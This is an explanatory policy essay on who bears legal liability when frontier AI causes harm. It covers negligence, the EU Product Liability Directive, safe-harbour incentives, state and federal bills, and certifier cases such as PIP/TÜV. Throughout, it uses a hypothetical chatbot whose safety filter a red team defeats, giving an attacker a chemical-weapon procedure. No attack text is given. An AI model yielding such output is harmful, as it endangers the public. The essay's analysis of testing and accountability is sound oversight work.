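Suppose a customer gets a usable procedure for a chemical weapon from the imaginary chatbot and injures people with the weapon. The victims sue, and the developer presents its clean audit report. The jury may consider the report and still find the company negligent. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, treats compliance with a statute as evidence of care that does not rule out negligence. A statute usually sets a minimum, and a reasonable company may have to do more.

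Courts treat industry custom in much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

How much an audit helps the company therefore depends on what the auditor checked. An Illinois audit could prove that the company installed the filter it had promised, but not that a reasonable company would have released the chatbot after a red team beat that filter on the ninth day. A report from chemists who had tried the same attack and failed would help the company far more.

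Legislatures can give compliance a stronger effect. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met mandatory federal safety standards, though the plaintiff can rebut this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. But that ruling relied on a clause in the medical device statute that overrides state requirements, and on a review in which officials spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application. The state laws on frontier models do not appear to give a private auditor's approval any comparable effect.

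### Europe's new rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and treats their developers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution, so a developer cannot escape liability by proving that it hired good testers.

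Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers whether the product met the relevant safety requirements, but it can find a defect even if the product met them all. If the product did not meet a mandatory requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes a defect. Lawyers will probably argue over whether the AI Act's duty to test general-purpose models is a requirement of this kind.

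Outside tests can still affect a case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an evaluator's report, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. Unless the member state has removed it, a manufacturer also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence fails if an evaluator's report describes the defect. A report that found no defect gives the defence some support, but two weeks of failed attacks by one team do not prove that nobody could have discovered it.

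Under the Directive, an evaluator's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, and the developer cannot exclude its liability by contract. However, the Directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in.

### What a safe harbour does to incentives

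A safe harbour protects a company from liability if the company meets a stated condition, such as passing an audit. Its effect depends on how much of a loss the developer would otherwise bear.

Suppose a flaw has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and the developer would have to pay a share *s* of that loss. A fix that costs *c* saves the developer money only if

*c* < *s* × *p* × *L*.

If *p* is 1% and *L* is $1 billion, *p* × *L* is $10 million. A fully liable developer (*s* = 1) will pay for any fix that costs less than $10 million. A safe harbour that cuts *s* to 0.2 lowers that limit to $2 million. The developer then has no financial reason to make fixes that cost between $2 million and $10 million, although each would prevent more harm than it costs. It will make them only if the evaluator demands them.

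Supporters of safe harbours expect evaluators to do that. They also argue, more generally, that developers would know in advance what the law requires of them, and that companies that would otherwise refuse outside testing would have a reason to accept it.

An extended example can test this case. Suppose a model has ten flaws, each with an expected loss of $10 million and a fix that costs $6 million. The developer would find five by itself, a strict evaluator seven and a lax one three. The developer repairs a flaw if this saves it money or if the evaluator makes repair a condition of certification. Leaving out the evaluator's fee, the results are:

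| | Flaws fixed | Net benefit to society | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, no outside testing | 5 | $20 million | $80 million |
| Safe harbour, strict evaluator | 7 | $28 million | $48 million |
| Safe harbour, lax evaluator | 3 | $12 million | $32 million |
| Full liability, compulsory strict evaluator | 7 or more | At least $28 million | At most $72 million |

The safe harbour is better than self-testing if the evaluator is strict. But the developer saves another $16 million by choosing the lax evaluator, which leaves society worse off than with no outside testing. A safe harbour makes a certificate more valuable, so developers have a stronger reason to look for an evaluator who will grant one easily.

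The last row matters most for AI laws. A state that can require testing does not have to offer the developer a liability shield in exchange for cooperation, and it does at least as well without one.

In practice, developers seldom bear the whole loss, even without a safe harbour. Victims may be unable to prove what caused their injuries, and a company worth $20 billion cannot pay for a $100 billion catastrophe, so *s* may already be 0.2 or less for the largest disasters. Liability alone then gives developers only a weak reason to take care, which is an argument for compulsory testing and against reducing liability further.

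### California considered a shield and dropped it

California's SB 813 began as a safe harbour. The March 2025 version would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the certification would have been an affirmative defence. A defendant who proved certification would have won even if it had been careless, unless it had committed intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

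The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) is highly critical of the bill. It describes a company that buys a certified application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, it says, the family could not sue the company or the application's developer. The analysis adds that such a company would have a reason not to look for dangers, because its misconduct could not be intentional if it did not know about them.

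The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Fathom, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, were qualified to become certifiers. The shield would therefore have increased demand for a service that its main advocate hoped to sell, though this does not make Fathom's arguments wrong.

A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because independent experts could update safety standards faster than government agencies can. That is a good reason to have expert certifiers, but not to let their certificates block lawsuits. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, pointed out that a company can already argue in court that it took enough care by following a good standard. They argued that injured people should not lose their claims because of a poor one.

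The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. This was a much smaller concession to developers than it may seem, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove a lack of care, and could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

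*SB 813* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that by July 2026 the bill no longer contained even the presumption. Newsom signed the final version on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported the bill, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed it because it might further fragment AI rules.

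The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under one of the law's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". That is close to the ordinary rule for negligence. The clause mentions that an audit took place but not its result, so a defendant might try to gain credit just for having had one, though a competent opposing lawyer would then ask what the auditor found.

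### Illinois considered a shield that required no outside test

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have given developers more protection and required less of them in return. It would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms were death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through conduct by the model that would be a crime if a human committed it.

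To qualify for the protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its own assessments. The protocol had to describe "whether and how" the company would use outside evaluators, so a company could say it would not. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's Code of Practice or by signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. The protection did not depend on the results of those tests.

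The threshold would have produced strange outcomes. A careless developer whose model killed 99 people would owe $990 million if a court valued each life at $10 million, but would owe nothing if the model killed 100 people in one of the listed ways.

The exception for recklessness would also have discouraged voluntary outside testing. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, and a written warning from an outside expert is strong evidence that the developer knew. A developer that relied on its own tests could therefore keep the shield more easily than one that had sought outside testing.

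Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill does not appear to have passed. That summer, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires an audit.

The best argument for such a liability shield is that unlimited liability for rare disasters could drive developers away or make insurance impossible to buy. A cap on damages with compulsory insurance would deal with that problem and still leave the developer paying part of any loss.

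### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The best-known case on whether a certifier is liable for a manufacturer's wrongdoing involves breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold them worldwide and filled many with cheap industrial silicone. EU law required an outside certifier, called a notified body, and PIP's was the German company TÜV Rheinland, which had approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before they arrived.

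French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP collapsed and a court later sent its founder to prison, but the company had no money to compensate the women. Thousands of them sued TÜV Rheinland.

One was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed and claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have noticed the wrong silicone if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what medical device rules required of a certifier.

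In February 2017, the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. It had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages from them.

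Schmitt lost in Germany that June because nothing showed that TÜV had received such a warning. But in another patient's case in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body for breaching its duties. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this in 2015, and the country's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent.

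The litigation exposed how little the rules had required, even where the women lost. The EU now makes notified bodies carry out surprise inspections of medical device manufacturers. The AI Act requires the notified bodies that certify high-risk systems to have liability insurance, unless their member state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself.

TÜV's legal position resembles that of an Illinois auditor. An auditor that never tries the chatbot can argue that the Illinois Act did not require it to. That defense would be much weaker if the auditor had read a memo about the successful attack on the filter and left it out of the report.

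### When American certifiers have to pay

American courts have allowed negligence claims against certifiers since at least the 1960s. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a fire extinguisher exploded and injured a worker. A federal court let the claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design, go to trial. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal.

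*Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) is the closest case to that of an AI evaluator. The association set standards for blood banks and inspected them. In the early 1980s it declined to recommend a test that would have screened out some of the blood carrying HIV, and William Snyder was infected by a transfusion in 1984. A jury assigned the association 30% of the fault, and New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict.

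Many of these claims depend on a rule about people who agree to perform a safety service. An evaluator that the chatbot company hired and that worked carelessly could be liable to strangers for physical injury if its carelessness increased the danger, if it had taken over a duty the company owed them, or if the company or the victims relied on its work. A red team that skipped half its planned attacks and reported a clean result might well be liable if the company released the chatbot because of the report. The victims would have a harder case if the company would have released it anyway.

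Courts are less willing to hold outside reviewers liable when the loss is purely financial. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's highest court held that investors who lose money after reading a careless audit generally cannot sue the auditor for negligence, though people the auditor meant to influence may have a claim for misrepresentation.

Outside testing does not necessarily reduce the developer's responsibility. Depending on the state, each careless party may owe the victim the whole loss or only its own share. In a state that uses shares, if an evaluator with 30% of the fault has no money, the victim could recover only 70% of the damages. Outside testing could therefore shift some liability from a rich developer to a poor evaluator, even with no safe harbour.

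### The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would keep responsibility from shifting to licensed verification organisations by making them immune from nearly all claims over a catastrophe. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Victims could not obtain documents from a verifier until it had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. A verifier that had followed the Act and the regulations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

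The definition of wilful misconduct comes from the law that protects vaccine makers in a public health emergency. It requires intent to achieve a wrongful purpose, so a verifier that approved a model after a week of lazy work would almost certainly be immune. Property owners could not sue even a corrupt verifier for a $5 billion loss. The bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention the immunity.

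The bill contains no similar protection for developers, and it preserves state laws that apply to everyone, which should include ordinary negligence law. So the developer would remain liable after a favourable assessment, and probably could not make the verifier pay part of the damages. But if the developer were bankrupt, as PIP was, the victims would have nobody else to sue.

The case for giving evaluators some immunity is reasonable. A nonprofit with $10 million could not survive a $1 billion claim, and few insurers would cover one. Without protection, good evaluators might refuse the work or fill their reports with so many disclaimers that nobody could use them. Liability far above an evaluator's assets also adds little deterrence, because the evaluator cannot lose more than it owns.

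Still, the bill goes further than this argument justifies. Congress could make verifiers liable for negligence up to a fixed multiple of their fee and require them to insure that amount. If the multiple were five, a verifier earning $5 million from a client might risk $25 million, which is enough to make its managers care about quality. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence, which would not compensate anyone harmed by a verifier's negligence.

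Some industry groups have asked for more auditor accountability than California's AB 1405 provides. In a letter on the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups wanted auditors to face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The groups opposed the bill, but they were right that auditors should face these consequences.

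### Audit washing

Whatever the courts decide, people inside a company may care less about a danger once an outsider has approved their work. Companies can also use a weak audit to reassure the public, as they use "greenwashing" to seem kinder to the environment. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu called this "audit washing" in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September 2026 that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

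In one example from the clothing industry, the Italian certifier RINA approved working conditions at the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi in August 2012, under a standard that covered health and safety. The certificate gave foreign buyers reason to think the factory was safe. Three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

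Psychology gives some reason to expect people to make less effort when others share a task. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. But engineers who spend months on a model are in a different position from students facing a sudden emergency.

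Nobody appears to have measured whether outside testing makes AI developers more careless. The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment suggests the opposite, but the dirtiest plants there faced penalties for what honest auditors found, and a developer that faces no penalties might react differently.

The risk that outside testing moves responsibility away from the developer probably depends on what the evaluator is asked to sign. If evaluators report only what they tried and what happened, an executive still has to decide whether the model is safe enough. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the verifier to sign an opinion on the company's response, which an executive could easily treat as permission. The verifier's judgement is useful to the government, but the bill would be better if it also required a named executive to sign a statement of why the company considers the model safe.

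### Knowledge that a developer cannot deny

Outside testing can also increase a developer's responsibility. If the chatbot company's own red team had got past the filter, the company might have lost the notes or described the attack as unrealistic. Once an independent team has sent it a dated report with the working prompts, the company can hardly claim it did not foresee the danger.

Knowing about a defect can greatly increase the damages a defendant has to pay. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto, partly because Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system. The plaintiffs had to obtain that evidence from Ford. An outside evaluator's report would be harder for a developer to hide, particularly if the evaluator could publish it.

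This bears on the *responsibility gap*, a problem in philosophy. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that we can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control its behaviour. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do, so when it causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

An outside finding closes the responsibility gap for the behaviour it describes. The chatbot's developer now knows that a patient attacker can get a weapon procedure out of the model, and the developer controls whether to release it, so both of Matthias's conditions are met. Many philosophers would blame the developer even without the report, because a company that chooses to sell an unpredictable machine is responsible for taking that risk. This seems right for foreseeable kinds of harm, but a specific warning makes the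 blame heavier and easier to prove.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, so a report in which testers predicted it could decide a case.

The same reasoning helps the developer when testers miss a flaw, because the developer can tell the jury that even independent experts did not foresee the danger. This argument is fair if the experts had enough time and access, but it would mislead the jury if they had only two days with a chat window. Juries need to know the limits of the evaluators' work to judge how much a clean result is worth, which is a practical reason to require evaluators to publish those limits.

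A company that fears what a report would prove has a reason not to commission one, or to commission it through its lawyers in the hope of keeping it confidential. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers hired a security firm to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that it would have skipped such a report without the threat of a lawsuit. An evaluation required by law should be even harder to keep from plaintiffs, since the developer would have to get it whether or not anyone threatened to sue.
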